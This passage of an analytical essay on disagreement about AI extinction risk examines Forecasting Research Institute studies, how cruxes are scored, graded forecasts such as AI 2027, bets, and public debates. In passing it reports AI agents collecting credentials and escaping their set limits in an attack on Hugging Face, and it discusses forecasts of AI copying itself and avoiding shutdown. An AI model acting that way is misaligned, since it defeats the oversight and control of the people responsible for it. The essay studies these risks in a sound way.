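| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, nearly all of it because concerned participants lowered their estimates, but argument between the two sides explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited events outside the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Another had learned that early humans' record of driving related species extinct was less bleak than it had seemed. The participant who moved from 65% to 55% mentioned the forum discussions, and the sixth gave no reason.

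Whether the sceptics moved towards their opponents depends on which average we use. Their median estimate rose slightly, but their mean fell because the sceptics with the highest estimates lowered them. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error.

Their reasons varied a lot in quality. One sceptic, who had started at one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must already be too low, which is right, because someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. The sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, then tenfold again, and said the second increase had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

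### Did they understand each other?

Each side could state the other's case, which suggests that misunderstanding did not keep them apart. At the end of the project, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, both groups said that extinction takes many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that most of the evidence is theoretical. Sceptics could also explain why concerned participants thought it hard to give AI safe aims and expected commercial pressure to make firms careless.

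Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as evidence against the idea that poor engagement or misunderstanding explains the dispute, calling it moderate in their results and strong in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the researchers themselves judged how closely the summaries resembled each other and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said unprompted that it hadn't. Seven of the sceptics were satisfied with their opponents and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. A stricter test would have asked each side to tell genuine statements of its own views from imitations written by opponents.

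People can also summarise an argument correctly without appreciating how strong it is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he sees no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is also no evidence that they would still have disagreed.

### How to score a crux

FRI also suspected that the sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, some event before 2030 should bring them much closer together. To compare events, the researchers needed a score that reflected both how much an event would change people's minds and how likely it was. For example, a robot uprising next year would persuade nearly every sceptic, but it is a poor crux because hardly anyone expects it.

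A sceptic might put the risk at 1% and a concerned person at 20%. They consider some event that may happen by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic will move to 4% and the concerned person to 26%. If it doesn't, they will move to about 0.7% and 16%.

A person's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to their present one, so these numbers determine how likely each of them must think the event is. The sceptic must give the event a 10% chance, since 10% of 4 plus 90% of 0.67 is about 1. By the same arithmetic, the concerned person must give it 40%.

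The midpoint of these two chances is 25%. With that weight, the expected gap between the two people falls from 19 percentage points to 17. FRI instead takes the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 9 and the concerned person's are 2 to 3, so the mean is the square root of 1/9 times 2/3. That gives odds of about 0.27, or a probability of 21%, and the expected gap is then 16.8 points.

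FRI also measures the disagreement itself on a different scale. It asks how much the sceptic would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the concerned person's estimate if the concerned person were right, asks the same thing the other way round, and adds the two gains. The accuracy score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For two people with estimates *p* and *q*, the sum simplifies to:

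disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × log₁₀(odds of *p* ÷ odds of *q*)

In FRI's own example, one person says 60% and the other 1%. The formula gives 0.59 × 2.17, or 1.28, which matches the published figure. The value of a crux, which FRI calls its value of discrimination, is the present disagreement minus the disagreement people can expect after they learn the answer. A positive value means that they should end up closer together, and a negative value means that they should end up further apart. For our two people the results are:

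| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 20% | 19 | 0.265 |
| The event happens | 4% | 26% | 22 | 0.204 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.7% | 16% | 15.3 | 0.223 |
| Expected, at a 21% chance | | | 16.8 | 0.219 |

The expected gap falls by 12% when measured in percentage points and by 17% on FRI's scale. If the event happens, the gap in points grows, but the score on FRI's scale falls because the concerned person's estimate is now 6.5 times the sceptic's rather than 20 times. FRI's scale has some merit, because a sceptic who goes from 1% to 4% has reason to support about four times as much spending on prevention, and the gap in points doesn't reflect that.

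A second score, the value of information, measures how much accuracy each person, taken separately, can expect to gain from learning whether the event happened. FRI reports it as a percentage of what that person would gain from learning whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. In our example, the score is about 6% for the sceptic and 1.5% for the concerned person.

### The best cruxes before 2030

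Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and had people spend about an hour on each of four questions.

The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. FRI considered every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned person, 121 in all, and some version of this question was the best crux available for 49 of them.

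The answer to the METR question still would not settle much. In the pair that FRI uses as its typical case, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned person put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. On FRI's scale, the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap to 21.48 points, apparently by applying the percentage to the gap itself. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points, so the expected reduction is about one point either way.

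Most of that gain would come from METR finding no such abilities by 2030, which would move the median concerned participant from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The table shows the median forecasts for several questions. Each figure can come from a different person, so the rows don't always add up.

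| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics / concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics / concerned | Risk if not: sceptics / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.1% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 17% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% | 0.1% / 32% |
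| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 40% | 0.12% / 19% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a solution to misalignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 0.1% / 2% | 0.1% / 24% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 10% / 25% | 0.1% / 25% | 0.1% / 25% |

Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median member of either group would not change their estimate of the risk if American growth sped up, or if a law required tests before firms release AI systems. Some of these questions may have been badly worded. For example, many participants thought 4% growth could easily happen without AI.

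The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But when participants assumed that such growth would occur, ten thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as proof that people can control powerful AI, others as proof that dangerous AI is on its way. Two people could therefore argue about whether AI will transform the economy without noticing that they disagree about what that would mean for the risk.

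Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the dispute. To some extent, this result was unavoidable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to putting it at 1% or above in 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. Low estimates therefore guarantee small *expected* changes, even when a surprise would cause a large one. FRI also tested the questions only one at a time, and several alarming events together might move people much further.

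### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. Asked how likely it is that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. The two groups disagreed about the consequences. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

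Sceptics expect the delay because they foresee a long tail of tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and slower progress in robotics than in mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that people develop such AI but don't use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, each caused by AI or by people misusing it. The median chances were:

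| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Karger takes this to mean that both groups worry about AI but disagree about timing. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, had expected sceptics to be confident that people would make AI safe, and was surprised that many thought only that things would take longer to go wrong.

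This reading has some merit, but the questions changed in two ways, covering milder harms as well as a longer time horizon. The concerned side's final estimate of existential catastrophe was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, the concerned side's estimate was only about five times the sceptics'. So a good part of the agreement comes from asking about milder harms, even without the longer horizon. The sceptics even gave a higher probability than the concerned side, 4% against 2%, to misuse that makes life much worse by 2100.

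The wider question doesn't resolve the dispute about mass death this century. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The difference in timing also matters for policy, because somebody who expects the danger around 2300 may support research on it today but has little reason to slow down AI development now.

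We should also be careful about the long-horizon forecasts, because the sceptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to about 40%, not 30%. Medians needn't add up, but a discrepancy of that size fits the participants' own view that such forecasts were very speculative.

### Whose change of mind would count?

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. If three of five well-known safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

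Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' views as evidence, which need not involve tribal loyalty. The reasoning is that if people who reason well have changed their minds by 2030, something must have persuaded them. That is sensible, but it depends on already knowing who reasons well, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. It also means that some evidence can widen the disagreement. FRI found that the question about safety researchers would be expected to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and if they don't, the concerned person would become more worried while the sceptic's view would stay the same.

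FRI's last hypothesis was that the dispute reflects differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned thought that past technologies were a poor guide. Each side also distrusted the other's argument because it seemed to rely on a long chain of assumptions. As one concerned participant described it, sceptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a low chance of extinction, while the concerned list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, multiply those probabilities and get a low chance of survival.

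Karger says there is significant evidence for this hypothesis and for the one about long-term expectations. The evidence for a difference in worldview is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' reading of the discussions. They didn't check whether the same people also disagreed about, say, nuclear power or economic forecasts. The tournament offers some indirect support, since people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to do so for others.

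### How much can 22 people tell us?

Each side had eleven people, so different participants could have produced a different ranking of cruxes. FRI checked this by drawing many random samples from its own participants. A few results were robust, such as the value that the concerned placed on the safety researchers' opinions. Among the sceptics, the order of most questions looked like noise.

The way FRI chose participants probably made agreement less likely. It wanted people who disagreed strongly, so it left out most of those in the middle, who might be easier to persuade. All the sceptics had also just spent months in a tournament where experts tried to persuade them, and their forecasts were still below 1% at the end, so FRI was testing argument on people who had already resisted it. Forecasts that low were not unusual among superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%.

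The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned, so we can learn more from the result about the sceptics. They read the case for concern and questioned its advocates, and their median hardly changed. That is fairly good evidence that more exposure to the arguments doesn't convince this kind of sceptic. The concerned had no matching reading list, so we know less about how thorough exposure to sceptical arguments would affect them.

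Open Philanthropy's role is a fair reason for suspicion, because it paid for the study, recommended reading for the sceptics and helped choose who would speak for the concerned side. A funder worried about AI would presumably have liked the sceptics to change their minds, but they didn't. The greater danger is that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended people who share their own version of the case for concern, leaving other versions unrepresented.

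The forecasts about cruxes have a more basic weakness, because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during those two months because of the political response to AI. Answers also varied with time to think. FRI asked concerned participants what they would estimate the risk to be after two escalating disasters caused by AI. The median answer was 37% in the ten-minute version, but 17% after about an hour's thought, lower than the group's starting estimate.

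This work dates from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the exercise with people who have seen the systems of 2026. The original 22 participants would be worth asking again, since they wrote down in advance how they would react to particular events. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents collected credentials and escaped the limits set for them, is relevant to their best crux but does not settle it, because the METR question also requires an evaluator to conclude that such systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

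## Do past predictions show which side to trust?

Each side can point to the other's failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, lists four prominent misses by people who expected fast progress. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Amodei predicted that it would write 90% of code. Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from the other side. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called a 2025 forecast of great advances in mathematics "pure fantasy", but OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems.

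Lists of past predictions prove little, because whoever compiles them chooses what to include. A fair comparison needs people from both sides to answer the same questions in advance, and somebody to score all the answers.

Even then, the scores cover only part of the dispute. The case for concern begins with the claim that AI will surpass people, and forecasts of AI's test results help show who judges that claim well. They are much weaker evidence about misalignment, or about whether people would correct it in time. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction also can't be scored as correct, because no one would survive to score it.

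### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers, and the institute scored them itself. Four concerned AI's results on well-known tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
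|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were also less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row shows how strongly the result favours the experts' view of AI progress. Each result was two to four times as likely on the experts' view. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that assumes the results were independent. They all depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so a factor of three or four is more realistic.

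The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

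The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. It found correlations close to zero, and none were statistically significant. But the accuracy score also covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so it measures general forecasting skill. It doesn't show whether the individual forecasters who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about AI.

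The scoring gives no sign that people with lower estimates of the risk are more accurate about events, although an earlier result had seemed to favour the sceptics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reported that the participants who were best at predicting *other people's* forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, who were only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

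The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but correcting that error would apparently leave most of their disagreement with the AI experts in place. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI will be able to replace human labour cheaply. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, and only about 20 experts answered.

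### Newer forecasts

The institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In its first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

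Todd sits on this panel and scored some of its forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent test results also suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact from nine months earlier.

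Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that company heads predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AI might well match people by 2030, but does include personal forecasting failures, such as giving only a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027. Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This favours people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly even when its abilities improve fast.

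Superforecasters have not always predicted the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that they expected AI to beat the best human forecasters by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Even 2028 may have been too late. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute's own analysis in July 2026 suggested AI had already matched the best humans.

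*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is evidence of how well people concerned about AI forecast. It scores the predictions of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The research group Epoch AI wrote it with the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose work we discuss below.

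| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted the test results well but were poor at predicting how the world would respond. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because they were predicting one year ahead rather than three, and after ChatGPT's release rather than before it. People in this group who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the test results than people who expected them later.

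Concerned researchers have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In an older forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, according to a review quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

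In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a scenario they had helped write. They found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At that rate, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while scores on software repairs were well behind.

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average over categories. In July 2026 they raised their overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead put it at 70 to 90%. They had dropped some older predictions by then, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set. They also reported that China had not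 merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and that American AI firms had weaker security than it assumed.

In November the same group reported an error in the other direction. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI development there was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace a firm's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless firms deliberately slow down.

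This is a lot to conclude from one report. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of what *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's tests predict, and that the gap is growing. Even Mowshowitz, who has the same worries, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

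The authors deserve credit for publishing predictions others can check and for admitting errors. But nearly all the predictions they have graded are about capability, money or politics. As another LessWrong commenter objected, nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

### The long record of failed warnings

Sceptics can also point out that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and that some modern warnings came from scientists. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen.

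Concerned people can give the same reply as to the record of past technologies, that survivors only ever observe failed forecasts of extinction.

Suppose that 20 past warnings of extinction each had a 10% chance of coming true. Humanity would have had only about a 12% chance of surviving all of them. Some philosophers would therefore take our survival as evidence that the true chances were lower. Others think it is no evidence, since nobody would have been alive to observe any other outcome.

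Whoever is right about that, the reply doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed forecasts, because people survive famines, wars and epidemics and can observe whether forecasts of them come true. If warnings of extinction had often been nearly right, we would also expect history to contain more disasters that killed a large share of humanity. The reply weakens one argument for scepticism, but it gives no reason to believe any particular warning about AI.

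A failed warning is also weak evidence against the person who made it if they gave it a low probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. If such an AI arrives by late 2027, Christiano will have given that outcome 33 times the probability that a sceptic who says 1% did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 1.5 times the probability Christiano did, so a quiet 2027 wouldn't refute him. His forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI development down, so a slowdown would leave it untested.

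### Bets and loans

A bet can show whether people believe what they say, but this doesn't work for extinction, because if the concerned person wins, neither side is alive to pay or collect. A sceptic can therefore offer the bet at no risk, and a concerned person who refuses it reveals nothing about their beliefs.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Someone who values money now and money in 2030 equally would find these terms attractive only if they put the risk by then above 50%. Most concerned people put it much lower, so they could refuse the same offer and still be sincere.

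The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. An ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a borrower who expects doom should choose whichever is cheaper. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. The commenter conceded that banks might have better terms, and that the offer wouldn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after human-level AI.

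Opponents can instead bet on something that should happen earlier if one of them is right. They could use the best crux from the institute's 2023 collaboration, which was whether METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI can survive on its own in the wild. The median sceptic gave this 1% and the median concerned participant 25%. Suppose the sceptic agrees to pay $90 if this happens and the concerned person agrees to pay $10 if it doesn't. By their own estimates, the sceptic would gain $9 on average and the concerned person $15, so both have a reason to accept. The winner would have shown better judgement about what AI can do, but the two would still disagree about extinction almost as much as before.

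## Do staged debates change anyone's mind?

In the 2023 collaboration, opponents argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. A staged debate lasts an hour or two and takes place in front of an audience, so we shouldn't expect the speakers to change their minds much. But a debate can still inform the audience and expose errors that neither side would have found alone.

The aims of finding errors and winning votes can conflict. A speaker who admits on stage that a new point weakens their case has helped to find an error, but will probably lose votes for it.

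### The Munk Debate of 2023

Munk Debates, a Canadian series, polls its audience before and after each event, and the side that gains votes wins. On 22 June 2023 it sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal research institute Mila and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

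CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced an earlier episode of the same series, in which Mitchell debated Russell, a computer scientist, on whether the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time.

Before the Toronto debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which the moderator thought might be a record. Each speaker then had six minutes for an opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

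The closing vote failed. An unexplained result of 61% to 39% appeared on the screen, the moderator tried a show of hands, and the organisers finally asked people to vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners. Applied to the opening vote of 67% to 33%, that swing gives a final result of 64% for the motion and 36% against.

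It is unclear how many people answered the email, and those who did were not a random sample. If nobody had changed their mind, but 35% of the motion's supporters and 40% of its opponents had replied, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. Even a random sample would have needed about 1,000 replies to distinguish a three-point drop from chance.

Even a complete count could be misleading, because the side that starts with two-thirds of the audience has twice as many people to lose. If 9% of each side had switched, the motion would have lost six points of support and gained three, again ending at 64%. LeCun and Mitchell would have won even though both sides were equally persuasive.

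The organisers introduced an article about the event on their website by saying that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023), but three points is the *net* change. In the example above, 9% of the audience changed sides, and the true figure could be much higher. The organisers could find out only by matching each person's two votes.

Three points is also a small swing for this series, whose median is about six and whose largest swings reached 28. The series had also had trouble counting votes before. In 2018 the organizers announced that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, had won over part of the audience, then corrected the result the next day to no change.

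The vote would be hard to interpret even if it had worked perfectly, because the motion included no probability or date. A listener whose estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 5% might have voted for the motion both before and after the debate.

### How the speakers missed each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed five ways the speakers talked past each other. He favours the concerned side and gives AI more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years.

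One confusion was about whether to count future safety work when judging the threat. LeCun said AI poses no existential threat because people will solve the problem, whereas Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody solves it. Byrnes compares this to fires in a city. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread, while the fire chief treats them as an extremely serious problem, and both can be right.

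The speakers also kept returning to when human-level AI will arrive and whether language models will lead to it, though the motion mentions neither. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. LeCun thought human-level AI might come just as soon, but by a different route. Mitchell saw no danger in the foreseeable future and did not say how many years that covers. Byrnes, who is on Bengio's side, criticises him for coming close to conceding that only people who expect such AI within 20 years have reason to worry.

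Byrnes's other three complaints are that both sides tried to create a mood as well as make arguments, that everyone drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do, and that Mitchell treated talk of extinction as a distraction from misinformation and bias. The policy question is separate, since Byrnes himself rates the risk as high but was weakly against the ban on training very large models that others were proposing at the time.

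Byrnes objects that Mitchell's argument assumes the motion is false, which is the weakness we noted earlier in this kind of objection.

In MLST's podcast episode *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, two sceptical viewers, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, complain instead that the panellists' arguments are largely speculative. They object that Tegmark said AI has an unparalleled "blast radius" but gave no credible mechanism by which it would kill everyone. Byrnes thinks a danger can deserve attention before anybody has a tested model of it. He argues that if astronomers saw alien spaceships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, but it would be wrong to call that chance negligible.

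Viewers could also come away with wrong facts. One published a table of the speakers' positions that included an estimate of 10 to 50% for existential risk. The person who gave the estimate replied that it was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. The viewer who made the table knew the subject well and wrote thousands of words about the debate, so casual listeners probably misheard more.

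Byrnes's most useful suggestion is that his main disagreement with LeCun is about a technical design. LeCun believes he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes has studied the same design and thinks it would produce an AI that pursues its own interests. If LeCun came to agree with Byrnes, several of his other arguments would fail, including the one that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs. But a general audience can't judge the details of a technical proposal in an evening.

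### Four sealed estimates

By September 2026 the subject had a much larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. On 17 September the British podcast *The Diary of a CEO* published a debate of more than two hours on whether AI could make humanity extinct. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the debate passed 1.6 million views on YouTube in less than a day.

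The host, Steven Bartlett, asked each guest to bring an envelope containing their probability of extinction:

| Guest | Sealed estimate | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Certain, if somebody builds a general superintelligence | No change |
| Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian centre for AI safety | Much more than 10% | No change |
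| Ed Zitron, podcaster and critic of the technology industry | 0% | 1% |
| Andrew McAfee, researcher at MIT | About 0%, a "rounding error" | No change |

Sealed answers are a good idea because guests can't adjust their figures after hearing the others, but they don't help if the guests answer different questions. Yampolskiy's certainty applies only if somebody builds a system better than any human at every mental task. Zitron said zero because he doesn't think language models will lead to such a system. The two most extreme answers are therefore compatible.

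Zitron's move to 1% was the only change of the evening. According to Infobae, he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own. He had added a second route to disaster without accepting his opponents' argument, and his view of misalignment apparently did not change. He also gave the new figure aloud to people who had just spent two hours arguing with him, so some of the change may have been politeness.

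Zitron still deserves credit for moving from zero to 1%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who assigns a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence. He presumably never meant his zero that literally, but he and his opponents can discuss an estimate of 1%.

McAfee conceded more facts than Zitron but changed his mind less. He said OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents, cybersecurity had entered a new era, and people, himself included, had underestimated AI progress for years. He then said his estimate had not changed during the conversation. This can be consistent, since a person may accept all these facts and still think none of them makes extinction more likely.

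McAfee's main argument was about the harm of slowing down. By his figure, about 40,000 people die in traffic accidents each year, and he thinks self-driving cars would prevent at least 90% of those deaths. This is relevant to what we should do, though not to how likely extinction is. On his numbers, delaying self-driving cars by a year would lead to about 36,000 deaths. In a world of roughly 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 4 or 5 in a million. McAfee's argument therefore works only if his "rounding error" is extremely small, or if slowing down wouldn't reduce the risk. It also doesn't apply to every proposal, since Yampolskiy wanted to ban general superintelligence but keep systems built for a single task, such as driving.

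McAfee also said that for him to call for regulation, an AI would have to take over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and run people over, with nobody able to switch it off for a week or a month. People worried about AI risk will find that threshold far too high, because people would die before it was met. But it is a definite answer to a question many sceptics never face, and his opponents now know that another break-in to a company's servers won't change his mind.

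The guests agreed most about the AI firms. All four accepted the basic facts of the attack on Hugging Face. Zitron objected only to blaming "AI" for what companies had done, and compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun. He told the concerned guests that he disagreed with much of what they said but shared their view that the firms act recklessly. They agreed emphatically, although the three wanted different remedies. McAfee's criticism of OpenAI's containment is consistent with that view, but he did not join them in calling for a slowdown.

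### What happens to the audience

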